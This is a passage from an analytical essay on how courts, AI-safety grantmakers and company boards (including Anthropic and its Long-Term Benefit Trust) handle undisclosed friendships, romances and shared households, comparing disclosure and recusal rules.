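In both US cases, someone on the losing side found the evidence. Van Deelen and the port had a motive to look, and their searches took little skill. The records of the Houston house had been available for about six years, but no one has shown that the court or the Trustee looked for them.

Outsiders are unlikely to catch many such ties, because they rarely have both a reason to look and a public record to find. A friendship might never have come out if there had been no wedding photographs on a public page, and a romance might have stayed hidden if the couple had kept separate homes. Known cases probably overrepresent couples who buy property together and people who post their social lives online, and we can't infer much from them about how many other ties remain hidden.

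Official complaint systems have a different weakness. Many complaints against federal judges come from people who have just lost a case, so a true complaint can easily look like another grievance. People filed more than 1,500 of them in 2023, and chief judges dismissed over 90% without an investigation. Priscilla Richman, who wrote the complaint against Jones, reviewed 677 complaints as the Fifth Circuit's chief judge and set up only one special committee to investigate, according to the Texas Observer.

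A reviewer who receives an anonymous tip therefore needs some way to test it. Isgur had a letter that proved nothing, but a rule could have required Jones to answer its allegation in a signed statement. Lying in that statement would have been much more serious than keeping quiet. A funder could also compare its staff's home addresses with those of applicants, which would reveal shared homes without anyone asking about romance. This check would miss friendships, and tips and direct questions are still the most practical ways to find those.

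The penalties in these cases depended little on how close the relationships were. Hogg lost her job after failing to disclose where her brother worked, while the Lake Charles ruling did not punish a judge who had hidden a friendship of nearly 40 years. In both US cases, much of the loss fell on someone other than the judge who had kept quiet. Taking fees from a firm that also knew about the relationship is fair, and it gives other firms a reason to speak up. Taking an award from a client is harder to justify as a punishment, though it may be the only way to give the other side a fair trial.

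Some regulators penalise individuals. The SEC took action against a director of Church & Dwight, a consumer goods company, over an undisclosed friendship with an executive, and against auditors at Ernst & Young over close relationships with people at client companies. Personal penalties are better targeted, but they deter only people who think they might be found out. Jones's relationship stayed out of public view for about six years, and might have stayed hidden longer if Van Deelen's friend had not wanted help with dating.

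## Grantmaking for AI safety

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. At the bottom of its public write-up, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic with her brother. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the partnership.

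This statement was frank, and NIH, for one, publishes nothing like it, but readers couldn't tell from it what Open Philanthropy had done about the ties. In describing its process, the funder listed talks with OpenAI's leaders, other organisations and its technical advisers, but did not mention anyone stepping aside. It also didn't name the investigator, so Karnofsky may have had little part in the work. Still, whoever investigated the grant worked for him, so his recusal alone would not have resolved the conflict of interest.

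One critic took no position on whether the grant was unprincipled, but thought it damaged trust. The critic argued that if a funder avoids even the appearance of impropriety, nobody has to work out how suspicious each grant is.

### From public statements to private lists

Five months later, Open Philanthropy largely stopped publishing such statements and took down most of the old ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that its thinking had changed about which information is important to share, and that some disclosures had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed to understand a grant, and the OpenAI disclosure stayed online.

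The privacy argument is strongest for grantees. Removing old disclosure statements is harder to defend, because it also stopped outsiders from checking past grants. One critic, commenting on Habryka's *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, saw the change as part of a general move towards secrecy. Open Philanthropy had justified that move by citing the complexity of its decisions and the risk of helping hostile actors, but the critic couldn't see how either reason applied to conflicts of interest. Without disclosures, the critic felt they had to assume that any given decision might well be biased. That is probably too harsh, but donors who are never told about relationships can't tell whether a grant to a friend was a favour or a sound decision.

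Open Philanthropy still required staff to disclose ties internally, and its successor, Coefficient Giving, does the same. Under the current policy, each grant investigator must update a list of relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and preferably whenever a new conflict arises. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, mentors, former employers and anyone who supports the investigator financially, where these might overlap with the investigator's grants.

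The legal team reviews the list, in consultation with leadership and sometimes with the investigator, and recommends a remedy. The mildest is to tell the other people who must approve the grant about the conflict. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer assess the grant, and the strongest is to take the investigator off it. The choice depends on how intense the conflict is, whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, and the real or perceived risk of bias. At the start of every investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure that the manager and other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy. Disclosing too much is never held against anyone, but failing to disclose may be treated as a performance problem.

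In 2025, when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy, its summary said the legal team prepared a list of "material conflicts" that required the investigator to take certain steps. The current summary doesn't mention that list but still refers to required steps, so only the wording may have changed. The older summary also gave examples, including an employee who investigates a grant to a friend or romantic partner, or who supervises the person investigating it. The supervision example was worth keeping because it describes the difficulty with the OpenAI grant.

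The current policy also covers board seats, another part of that grant. Coefficient Giving generally discourages its staff from serving on boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers or share detailed feedback instead. Neither version of the policy names housemates or former partners, so an investigator would have to list them under "any other interests". This omission is surprising because the funder's best-known disclosure involved a shared house.

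The system's main strength is that people don't rule on their own conflicts. It works less well when a leader has the conflict, because the legal team consults the leadership. Outsiders see only the policy, so they don't know how often a close friendship has led to recusal and how often to an email to the other approvers.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft

The Long-Term Future Fund was a small committee of part-time grantmakers who distributed donors' money. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports people trying to do as much good as they can, already had a conflict policy for its funds, but it mainly covered financial and professional links. Habryka, one of the fund's managers, drafted a supplement on personal ties and asked for public comment.

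| The manager's tie to the applicant | Grounds for recusal? | Public if the manager stays and the fund makes the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Current partner, or a relationship that ended less than a year ago | Yes | Does not arise |
| Close family | Yes | Does not arise |
| A "substantial" relationship that ended more than a year ago | No | Yes |
| Partner of the manager's partner | No | Yes |
| Housemate | No | Yes |
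| A very close friend or partner works for the applicant or depends on them | No | Yes |
| Close friend | No | The manager must disclose it, but the draft doesn't specify to whom |
| Ordinary friend | No | No |

Habryka suggested that a past relationship was substantial if it involved more than three dates or lasted longer than two weeks. Close friends were people who had spent about four hours a month together over the past year (about 48 hours in total), alone or in a small group, giving each other a good deal of attention. A joint project also counted if it had at least $10,000 at stake or took more than 50 hours.

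A manager could check these numbers against a calendar, which is an advantage over deciding whether a friendship is "so tight" that people might question it. But hours measure recent contact better than loyalty. A best friend of 20 years who moved abroad and visits once a year would fall below the threshold, while someone from a weekly board-games evening might exceed it.

Habryka also listed softer warning signs, including a long history of online arguments with the applicant, a large difference in power, a major favour the manager had never repaid, and intense shared experiences such as a week-long silent retreat. The most useful sign was that the manager expected to find it unusually hard to turn the applicant down. Only the manager can know this, but it is a more direct sign of the danger than the number of dates.

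### Lost expertise

Many commenters were surprised that the draft required so few recusals. Habryka defended this by saying that the fund's managers couldn't realistically spend more than an hour of the whole committee's time on one grant. For most applications, one manager investigated while the rest provided basic oversight. Usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a project, and they were also the most likely to know the people behind it. Habryka expected that if friendship required recusal, very often only one manager would be able to vote.

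In Habryka's experience, a recused manager stops arguing for a grant, and colleagues who lack the manager's expertise let it drop. If they approve it anyway, they are mostly trusting the manager's word, and the vote looks more independent than it was. This matters more to a funder that practises what Open Philanthropy calls "hits-based giving", accepting many failures for a few great successes, because the person who sees why an odd project might succeed is often someone who knows the team well.

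Habryka's other argument was about incentives. If getting to know a grantmaker means a project loses its best advocate, sensible applicants will keep their distance, and grantmakers will avoid the people whose work excites them most.

Several commenters replied that a recused manager can still pass on information. Colleagues would then have to investigate more, which Habryka wanted them to do anyway when a grant involved a conflict. Recusal would also spare managers' friends the worry that the managers were judging them. Another commenter thought the recusal under discussion was too weak to achieve anything if the conflicted manager effectively still made the decision. Someone else couldn't imagine voting objectively on a grant to a housemate, or to someone they had dated until two years earlier, particularly if that person badly needed the money.

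One defender of the draft pointed out that chief executives constantly judge people they work with, like and have sometimes lived with, and that many do it well. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a company that keeps promoting the boss's friends may lose customers, while a fund that keeps giving them grants may see no clear sign of its mistake for years.

The evidence on whether reviewers' expertise outweighs their bias is mixed. At NIH, better-informed reviewers slightly improved funding choices despite their bias, but in Spain's professorial examinations, the bias of advisers, co-authors and colleagues outweighed the value of what they knew. Habryka's point about incentives holds for professional contact, since a good grantmaker has to talk to researchers, but it is much weaker for romances and shared homes. A grantmaker can learn about a project without living with the researcher,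 so a fund could recuse housemates and still learn most of what it needs.

Recusal can still cost applicants money. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications. The organisers listed "complicated conflicts of interest" among the reasons they couldn't fund some good ideas, but didn't count the ideas affected.

Habryka preferred seeking more references and outside opinions on a conflicted grant to recusal. The conflicted manager's vote would still count, perhaps at a lower weight, and any colleague could veto the grant. But a veto helps only if colleagues look closely at the grant, and with an hour for each one they might not. Reducing the weight of the manager's vote also doesn't stop colleagues from supporting a grant to please the manager, which is one possible explanation for the Swedish fellowship results.

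EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund and three others, later moved closer to the critics' position. Under a beta version of its internal policy, managers with a significant conflict, such as a romance, a close friendship or a shared home, would by default take no part in the discussion or the vote. They would also lose access to the evaluation document, so that colleagues could write freely. If the conflict involved a partner or best friend, colleagues would record their votes in that document instead of the managers' shared database. Colleagues could still ask the recused manager for information or an opinion, as they would ask any referee.

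The policy also covered cases where recusal would leave nobody able to assess an application. EA Funds would first try to pass the application to another good grantmaker. If that proved difficult, it preferred having someone with a conflict evaluate the application to having no evaluation, but only after the fund's chair and the executive director had discussed the case. This order makes more sense than the draft's, because the fund looks for an evaluator without a conflict before relying on one with a conflict.

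### Donors' trust and applicants' privacy

Habryka hoped that publishing ties would make up for the small number of recusals, since donors could see the conflicts and complain if any grants looked bad. One commenter compared Open Philanthropy to a private company because it mainly advised a few very wealthy people, who could ask for private details. The Long-Term Future Fund was more like a public company because it relied on outside donors who knew only what it published.

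A commenter objected that information about past romances should never become public. Some researchers might not apply if winning a grant meant an old relationship would be described online. Others might agree to disclosure because they needed the money, then regret it. The short threshold of two weeks drew particular criticism. Habryka replied that recusals would stay private, so managers could avoid publicity by recusing themselves. Another commenter wanted to let applicants request a particular manager's recusal, also to avoid publicity.

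The draft's wording caused a separate argument because it mentioned drug use, sexual relationships and "metamours" (a partner's other partners). Some readers thought this would put off cautious donors, and that describing such ties in detail would make a fund look stranger than calling them "important social relationships". Habryka considered vague language worse. Of the conflicts Habryka had seen lead to abuses of power, more than half came from romantic relationships, and the institutions' high-level policies had left them essentially unaddressed. This is one person's recollection, but it is a good reason to mention romantic relationships explicitly. A fund can do so without listing retreats and drugs on its donations page, and Habryka was open to splitting the policy into a short public version and a longer one.

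A more serious gap in the plan was that the fund would not publish conflicts for rejected applicants, because it did not publish rejections. If an applicant was rejected because a former partner voted no, the public would not learn of the relationship, even though the fund would have disclosed it if the applicant had won a grant with that person's support. Habryka acknowledged that this left many decisions without accountability and didn't know how to fix it.

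One commenter suggested a compromise modelled on the Australian Public Service. Managers would report any tie that might look suspicious to a reasonable person. A third party in the organisation would choose the remedy and keep a private record in case anyone raised concerns later. The process could take a single exchange of emails. Habryka disliked a related proposal for an external board, fearing it would lead to many boards whose members had too little time and nothing at stake. That concern is reasonable for a board but hardly applies to one named person handling reports by email.

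### What funders require in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's managers decided to step back, and they thought donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money. EA Funds has launched a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. Some of the former managers plan to continue part-time at two other grantmakers, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, so the difficulties of small committees remain.

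EA Funds has a general conflict-of-interest policy. Its help page about a sister fund, *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*, explains that managers "closely associated" with a potential recipient must recuse themselves from advocating for the grant. It is unclear whether a flatmate or an old friend counts as closely associated. Since merging with CEA, EA Funds has also reviewed managers' recommendations internally for due diligence and legal compliance, and a reviewer outside the fund's team could well be the person who receives disclosures. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that EA Funds has agreed to an outside evaluation of the new fund, which Giving What We Can plans for early 2027. The evaluators could usefully ask how often managers have recused themselves.

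The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits "recommenders", who rate how valuable it would be to fund each applicant, and an algorithm combines their ratings with those of the funder, Jaan Tallinn. The Fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million for 2026. According to a recommender in an earlier round, recommenders declared conflicts of interest while looking over the list of applications, and the group voted on those conflicts at its first meeting. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions but otherwise stayed out of the discussion of that applicant and couldn't direct money to it. The Fund's announcement for 2026 contains no rule on personal ties.

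Recusal and disclosure rules matter more in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process than on an ordinary committee. The Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over those that everyone mildly likes. This helps unusual projects, and it means recusal does less harm to a project's chances, because another enthusiast can replace the recommender who steps aside. But it also means that one recommender who doesn't disclose a friendship with an applicant may be enough to win that applicant a grant. Three of the 12 recommenders in 2025 were anonymous, so outsiders who knew about a friendship with one of them couldn't have recognised the conflict. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant they dislike, which the Fund marks with an asterisk, but they can't object to a friendship they don't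 know about.

In 2026 the Fund's partner organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp, also began to consult outside groups about proposed grants that might do harm. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes nine participants, five of them anonymous, who gave non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposals. Survival and Flourishing Corp chose them from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. Three of the four named participants had been recommended for grants the previous year, including FAR AI, for $919,000. Participants may abstain when asked about a friend's or a rival's project, but the published description doesn't require them to. Only the corporation's staff and funders see who gave which opinion, which encourages participants to be candid but also conceals any grudges behind their opinions.

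Manifund gives individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets. It sometimes lets them fund projects they advise or are involved in, after a stricter check, but generally not their own salaries. It has no published rule on partners, friends or housemates. Instead, it publishes the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasons for every grant, so readers can look for ties themselves. Some donors volunteer this information. On Manifund's site, one person who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure mentioned their own employer in the explanation. But readers who don't already know about a friendship can't learn of it from the explanation unless the donor includes it.

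A government funder would apply its own rules. If an AI safety researcher applied to the National Science Foundation, for example, the rules described earlier would require panellists to report a close friendship with that researcher.

Money from AI companies' employees has changed who makes grants, but there is little public sign that it has changed the conflict-of-interest rules. Manifund writes in *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI labs and until now had little money of their own to give. It has asked them to fund part of their own budgets, and in *Why self fund your regranting* it invites anyone with at least $50,000 to join on similar terms. Neither announcement adds a conflict-of-interest rule.

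An engineer who gives a friend $50,000 of her own savings betrays no donor, but she should still mention the friendship, because her endorsement can influence how other people's money is spent. Manifund encourages its regrantors to treat one another's choices as evidence, and they sometimes add money because a colleague with a good record has already endorsed a project. Its public explanations also help small projects when they apply to larger funders. The case for a rule is much stronger if the engineer's budget is partly her own and partly a donor's, because nobody can tell whose money went to the friend.

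### One applicant, two conflicted managers

Suppose a researcher asks a fund for a year's salary, and five managers decide whether to grant it. She lives with one of them and dated another for six months until they broke up two years ago. The other three don't know her.

| Rule | The housemate | The former partner | Who can still decide | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund draft | Tells colleagues, may vote | Tells colleagues, may vote | All five | Both ties, if both managers take part and she gets the grant |
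| Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving | Lists the tie, and the legal team recommends a remedy | The same | Depends on the remedy | Nothing by default |
| NIH | Reports the tie, and the review officer rules | The same, if it could affect impartiality or appear to | Probably three | Nothing |
| US federal ethics rule | Automatically faces the reasonable-person test | Faces it only under the general provision | Three or four | Nothing by default |

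Under the Long-Term Future Fund's draft, both managers could vote. Suppose the committee approved the grant by three votes to two, with both in favour. The fund would show the researcher its write-up before publishing it, and she could ask for changes or for a new vote without the two managers. But if she asked for a new vote to keep her past relationship private, she could lose the grant, because the other three had voted two to one against it. If both managers withdrew at the beginning, she would keep her privacy and the other three would decide. If she and her former partner had gone on only two dates in ten days, the draft's rule on past relationships would not have applied.

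Open Philanthropy had investigators and approvers, as Coefficient Giving does now, instead of a committee of five equal voters. If the housemate were the investigator, the legal team would probably give the file to someone else, since three colleagues have no tie to the researcher. If the former partner were one of the approvers, the team might only require disclosure to the others. These are guesses, because the policy lists factors and leaves the decision to the lawyers. The researcher might never learn which remedy they chose.

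NIH's list of close relatives includes neither housemates nor former partners, so the officer who runs the panel would decide under the general test whether the applicant's housemate and former partner can review her application. Since three other members have no conflict, the officer would have strong reason to send both out of the room and deny them the file. Both could still score her competitors, so in a small grant round it would be safer to bar them from reviewing those applications too.

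The federal rule treats the two managers most differently. Its list of covered relationships includes anyone in an employee's household, so the housemate would have to recuse herself if a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality, unless the agency authorised her to continue. An official would find it hard to justify authorising her with three colleagues available. The list doesn't include former partners, so the other manager would first judge for himself whether the break-up still mattered.

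The case becomes harder if only the housemate understands the research. The draft would still let her vote. NIH could recruit another specialist, and Coefficient Giving could commission an independent reviewer. A federal official could give more weight to the difficulty of replacing her. EA Funds' beta policy included a very similar example, in which the only knowledgeable manager lives with a technical AI safety researcher and other grantmakers are too busy or lack good judgement. The fund would discuss the conflict, perhaps bring in the executive director or trustees, and might still make the grant.

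In the original case, both managers should withdraw, even though the former partner might be fair. Keeping him would add only a fourth vote, and people would wonder about his motives however he voted. If only the housemate understands the research, she can answer written questions, and an outside specialist can check her answers.

### Paid staff and part-time committees

Coefficient Giving's system suits a fund with paid staff because it needs someone with time to read the lists, colleagues who can take over a file, and records that remain when people leave. A full-time team such as the Transformative AI Fund's could copy most of it, with an administrator in place of a legal department. Its rules should name housemates and former partners, and send a leader's own conflicts to a trustee or someone else who doesn't report to that leader. The team could also publish a yearly count of grants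 that involved a personal tie and the remedies applied, which would give donors much of the information they lost in 2017 without identifying anyone.

A part-time committee with only an hour for each grant can't weigh several factors for every friendship. It needs a short list of ties that automatically require recusal, which should at least include partners, recent partners, close family and housemates. The list could exempt very large households, since one commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's draft had lived with more than 18 people and hardly knew some of them. Close friends should normally step aside too, as in EA Funds' beta policy, but a committee that would otherwise have nobody competent left could ask the chair for an exception. The committee should also arrange in advance to exchange applications it can't judge with another fund, because part-time managers don't have time to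 find a willing fund halfway through a round.

A regrantor who decides alone can't recuse themselves by leaving the decision to the rest of a committee. Manifund already reviews every grant and can veto it, so it could extend its stricter check to projects run by a regrantor's close friends. If a project is run by the regrantor's partner or housemate, Manifund could require a different regrantor to decide. It could also publish the relationship, which would fit its general approach, but the grantee should be able to refuse and have someone else consider the project instead.

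Grantmakers also have power over people they might want to date, and over friends who hope for money. Wise (2023), in *COI policies for grantmakers*, points out that ordinary workplace policies aren't designed for someone whose whole social circle sees them as a source of funding. Wise suggests a more lenient rule than EA Funds' beta policy, under which grantmakers should disclose that an applicant is a friend or housemate but need not recuse themselves. One programme Wise quotes goes further and lets people propose grants to friends, colleagues and even themselves, subject to closer screening. It treats romantic partners as the main conflict it can't overcome.

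Wise is stricter about what happens after a grant. Grantmakers should not ask out or date anyone they have funded, except perhaps after some time has passed and one of them has changed roles. If a relationship develops, the fund should tell the grantee that someone else will decide on any future application. Otherwise a grantee might start a relationship, or stay in one, for fear of losing the money. Telling the grantee clearly might prevent that, while a yearly list or a public disclosure would not, and even the smallest committee can do it.

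## Boards of AI companies

A company's directors appoint its chief executive, set the chief executive's pay and can dismiss them. US stock exchanges generally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent, so that they can make these decisions on the shareholders' behalf without obligations to the executives. Unlike grantmakers, who see new applicants in every round, directors judge the same few executives for years, so friendships have time to form after a director's independence is first checked.

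### How a board decides that a director is independent

Every year the company sends its directors a questionnaire about their jobs, finances and families. The board uses the answers to decide whether each director is independent. The company then publishes the board's decisions in its proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote on directors.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) sets some fixed tests for whether a director is independent. Directors fail if they have worked for the company in the past three years, if an immediate family member has been one of its executive officers in that time, or if the company has paid them more than $120,000 in a year, apart from directors' fees. Immediate family includes siblings, in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home, except domestic staff. A director who shares a flat with the company's finance chief therefore fails automatically,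 regardless of how close the two are.

Even if a director passes the fixed tests, the board must also positively determine that the director has no "material relationship" with the company, as BCLP's *Why Can't We be Friends?* (2024) stresses in its advice to directors. Nasdaq, the other large US exchange, has a similar general test for any relationship that the board thinks would interfere with independent judgement. A friendship can count only under these general tests, and the board usually has to rely on the director to mention it.

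### Six holidays with an executive

James Craigie ran Church & Dwight, a maker of household products, until 2015 and then stayed on its board, which later classified him as independent. In September 2024 the SEC accused him of hiding a close friendship with one of the company's executives. He settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *James R. Craigie* (2024).

Cooley PubCo (2024), a blog on securities law, summarizes the SEC's complaint. Craigie began mentoring the executive in about 2017, and they became friends. The two men and their spouses took six international holidays together, and Craigie paid more than $100,000 of the other couple's costs. They also spent long weekends together and stayed at his flat in Miami. The SEC alleged that Craigie did nothing similar for anyone else at the company, and that he told the executive to keep the friendship quiet.

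The exchange's fixed tests could not have caught this, because they mostly cover payments from the company to the director, and here the director was paying. The examples of material relationships in Church & Dwight's questionnaire included banking, charitable and family ones, but not friendship. The questionnaire did include a question about "any other relationship" with the company or its management, and Craigie answered no in three successive years.

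The friendship became important in 2022, when the chief executive was considering retirement and Craigie, as an independent director, could take a full part in choosing a successor. He joined other directors in voicing doubts about the internal candidates, including the executive who was his friend, which must have made him look impartial. But according to the SEC, he and the executive had also approached a close friend and former supervisor of the executive about the job. Craigie passed on that person's CV without disclosing the connections. He also told the executive that, if the company hired this candidate, the executive might eventually take over.

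When the company found out in 2023, it halted the search, and the chief executive postponed his retirement indefinitely. A special committee of the board investigated, and the board stopped classifying Craigie as independent. He agreed to pay a $175,000 fine and not to serve as a director or officer of a public company for five years. The ban was probably the heavier penalty, since the fine was less than double what he had spent on the holidays.

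The SEC's charge concerned misstatements to shareholders, which Cahill's *SEC Charges Former CEO and Board Member With Failure to Disclose Friendship* (2024) identifies as the descriptions of Craigie as independent in the 2021 and 2022 proxy statements. The SEC therefore didn't have to decide how close a friendship can be before a director no longer counts as independent. Foley's *SEC Enforcement Action Against Church & Dwight Director* (2024) finds little useful guidance on that question in the settlement, and Cooley PubCo raises the questions of whether an occasional dinner or weekend trip is acceptable and how many trips are too many.

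A company can avoid much of this difficulty by asking about facts. A director can honestly misjudge whether a friendship is "material", but is unlikely to forget taking six trips abroad with an executive. The company's questionnaire could ask whether a director has taken a holiday with an executive in the past three years, stayed at an executive's home, lived with an executive, or paid for an executive's travel. Craigie sat on other boards whose questionnaires were more explicit about what to consider.

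### Friendship in the Delaware courts

Stock exchange rules determine which directors a company may call independent. Delaware courts consider the narrower question of whether a particular director could judge a particular colleague fairly. Many large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware.

The question of directors' impartiality often comes up when a shareholder wants to sue an executive on the company's behalf. Normally the board decides whether the company should sue. The shareholder can bypass the board only by giving specific reasons to doubt that enough of the directors could decide impartially, and usually must do this before getting any documents through the lawsuit.

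In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a shareholder wanted to sue Martha Stewart, who controlled about 94% of the votes in her media company. The shareholder argued that some directors were not independent of Stewart because they were her friends, who moved in the same circles and had attended the same wedding. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a friendship compromises a director's independence only if it is so close that the director would risk their own reputation rather than the relationship.

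Later cases describe friendships that might meet this standard. In a 2015 case involving the Sanchez family's energy companies, a director had been friends with the chairman for 50 years and worked full-time for a firm the chairman had influence over. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a director of the games company Zynga and her husband co-owned an aeroplane with Mark Pincus, Zynga's founder and controlling shareholder. The court reasoned that few people own a plane together, and that sharing one takes the kind of continual planning that close friends do. It also gave weight to the fact that Zynga's board had not classed two other directors as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

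*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder who sued needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight of the 15 directors, and the lower court had found doubt about only seven. The Delaware Supreme Court added an eighth, W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief. The family that ran Blue Bell had hired him as an assistant in 1981, promoted him over the years, and later led a campaign that got a college building named after him. The lower court had been reassured because Rankin once voted against the chief executive's wishes on whether one person should both run the company and chair its board. The Supreme Court didn't think that vote settled whether he could support a lawsuit against the chief executive.

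That seems right, and the allegations against Craigie illustrate it well. A director can oppose a friend on one question and still protect them on a more important one.

These rulings show what a court will accept as a reason for doubt. They do not show that any director favoured a friend, because the courts had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true. They can still help anyone writing a questionnaire, because the judges looked at how long people had known each other, what they owned together and who had helped whose career. New York's judicial ethics committee relies on similar facts.

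### What Delaware changed in 2025

Delaware's Senate Bill 21, which amended the state's company law in March 2025, protects many deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest, provided disinterested directors approve them. A director isn't disinterested if they have a material relationship with someone who stands to gain. The definition covers family, financial, professional, employment "or other" relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity, so a close friendship can qualify.

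But the bill also makes it harder to prove that a friendship compromises a director. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, the court must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal they are not a party to. A challenger can rebut this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts".

Suppose Church & Dwight's board had asked Craigie to approve a deal that benefited his friend. The board had classified him as independent partly because he himself reported no other relationship with management. Under the new law, a court would therefore have presumed him disinterested. To overcome that presumption, a shareholder would have needed detailed evidence of a friendship that only the two couples knew much about.

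Senate Bill 21 also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, although they can still request directors' independence questionnaires. A shareholder may therefore see that a director answered "no" without seeing the emails that contradict that answer. This makes the questionnaire's wording more important than before, since a specific question at least produces an answer that someone can later check.

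### Relatives and housemates in company filings

US securities law has a separate rule for business between a company and people close to its leaders. Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a listed company to describe any transaction above $120,000, including salaries, in which it takes part and a "related person" has a material interest. The company must name the person, explain the connection and give the amount. It must also describe its policy for approving such transactions.

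Related persons include directors, executive officers, shareholders with more than 5%, and the immediate families of all of these. The SEC's definition of immediate family includes relatives such as parents, stepchildren and brothers-in-law, as well as anyone who shares the person's household, except a tenant or an employee. The household category covers ordinary housemates and unmarried partners who live together, but not unmarried partners who live apart.

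| Rule | Sibling | Housemate | Partner with a separate home | Close friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE fixed tests | Covered | Covered, except domestic staff | Not covered | Not covered |
| NYSE general test | If the board finds the tie material | If the board finds the tie material | If the board finds the tie material | If the board finds the tie material |
| SEC related-person rule | Covered | Covered, except tenants and employees | Not covered | Not covered |
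| Delaware courts | Usually enough to cast doubt | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence | Enough only if unusually close |

Company law therefore covers housemates better than the judges' rules do, but it is not much better on friends. Item 404 would not have required disclosure of Craigie's holidays however much he had paid for them, because a friend is not a related person and Church & Dwight was not a party to the trips.

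### Family ties at Anthropic

Anthropic's most important personal ties are public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, identifies Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela as president and chairperson of the board. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, joined the company's technical staff in January 2025 to help with safety strategy. Anthropic had not announced the hire but confirmed it when Mathews and Goldman (2025) asked about it for *Fortune*.

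Item 404 covers Karnofsky's job on two grounds, because he is one director's husband and another's brother-in-law. A listed company must publicly describe such a job if the salary is above $120,000. That is useful to investors, but the rule deals only with the money, so the description would not show who reviews his work or whether his wife and brother-in-law leave the room when the board discusses a safety policy he helped to write.

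Neither sibling could count as independent, since both are executives. Nasdaq ordinarily requires independent directors to propose new directors, which would keep Daniela Amodei off the nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt, however, because it is a "controlled company", meaning that one holder has power over most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, explains that Anthropic is using the exemption to put her on the committee.

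The holder is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that Anthropic created to keep the company to its public mission. The Trust has a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect a majority of the directors. It gained this power in stages, beginning with one of five seats, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Since the Trust elects those directors, a seat on the nominating committee probably gives the president less influence than it would elsewhere. Still, it is odd that the exemption lets a structure meant to check the founders free the company from a rule that would have kept one of them off that committee.

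Vacant board seats can matter as much as family ties because they can make tied votes possible. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, the board had seven seats in early October 2026, before the listing. The Amodeis held two, an investors' representative held one, and the Trust had filled three of its four. The six directors could split three to three, and the charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote. If the split had concerned his sister's pay or his brother-in-law's work, he would have needed to recuse himself from both the original vote and the tie-break.

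The founders also have considerable power outside the boardroom through a company they own, which has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The blog AI Lab Watch had earlier made a similar complaint about stockholders in general, and objected that outsiders could not check because Anthropic had not published the Trust's terms. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement publicly as an exhibit to the prospectus.

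### Who chooses the trustees

The trustees' independence matters more than any one director's because the trustees choose most of the directors. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Anthropic announced Richard Fontaine's appointment as a trustee, it said that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The company therefore has some say, but not the final say, over who supervises it.

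Anthropic explains its trustees' independence mostly in terms of money. The company describes arrangements that insulate them "from financial interest in Anthropic". When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) called the trustees independent of its management and investors and gave as the first reason that they hold no equity. A trustee who holds no equity could still be a close friend of the chief executive.

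It is fair to criticise the first trustees, whom Anthropic announced in 2023, for coming largely from the circle around one funder, Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky had co-founded. Zachary Robinson had been its chief of staff. Neil "Buddy" Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew and which Karnofsky had also co-founded. Paul Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei at the time of its 2017 grant to OpenAI.

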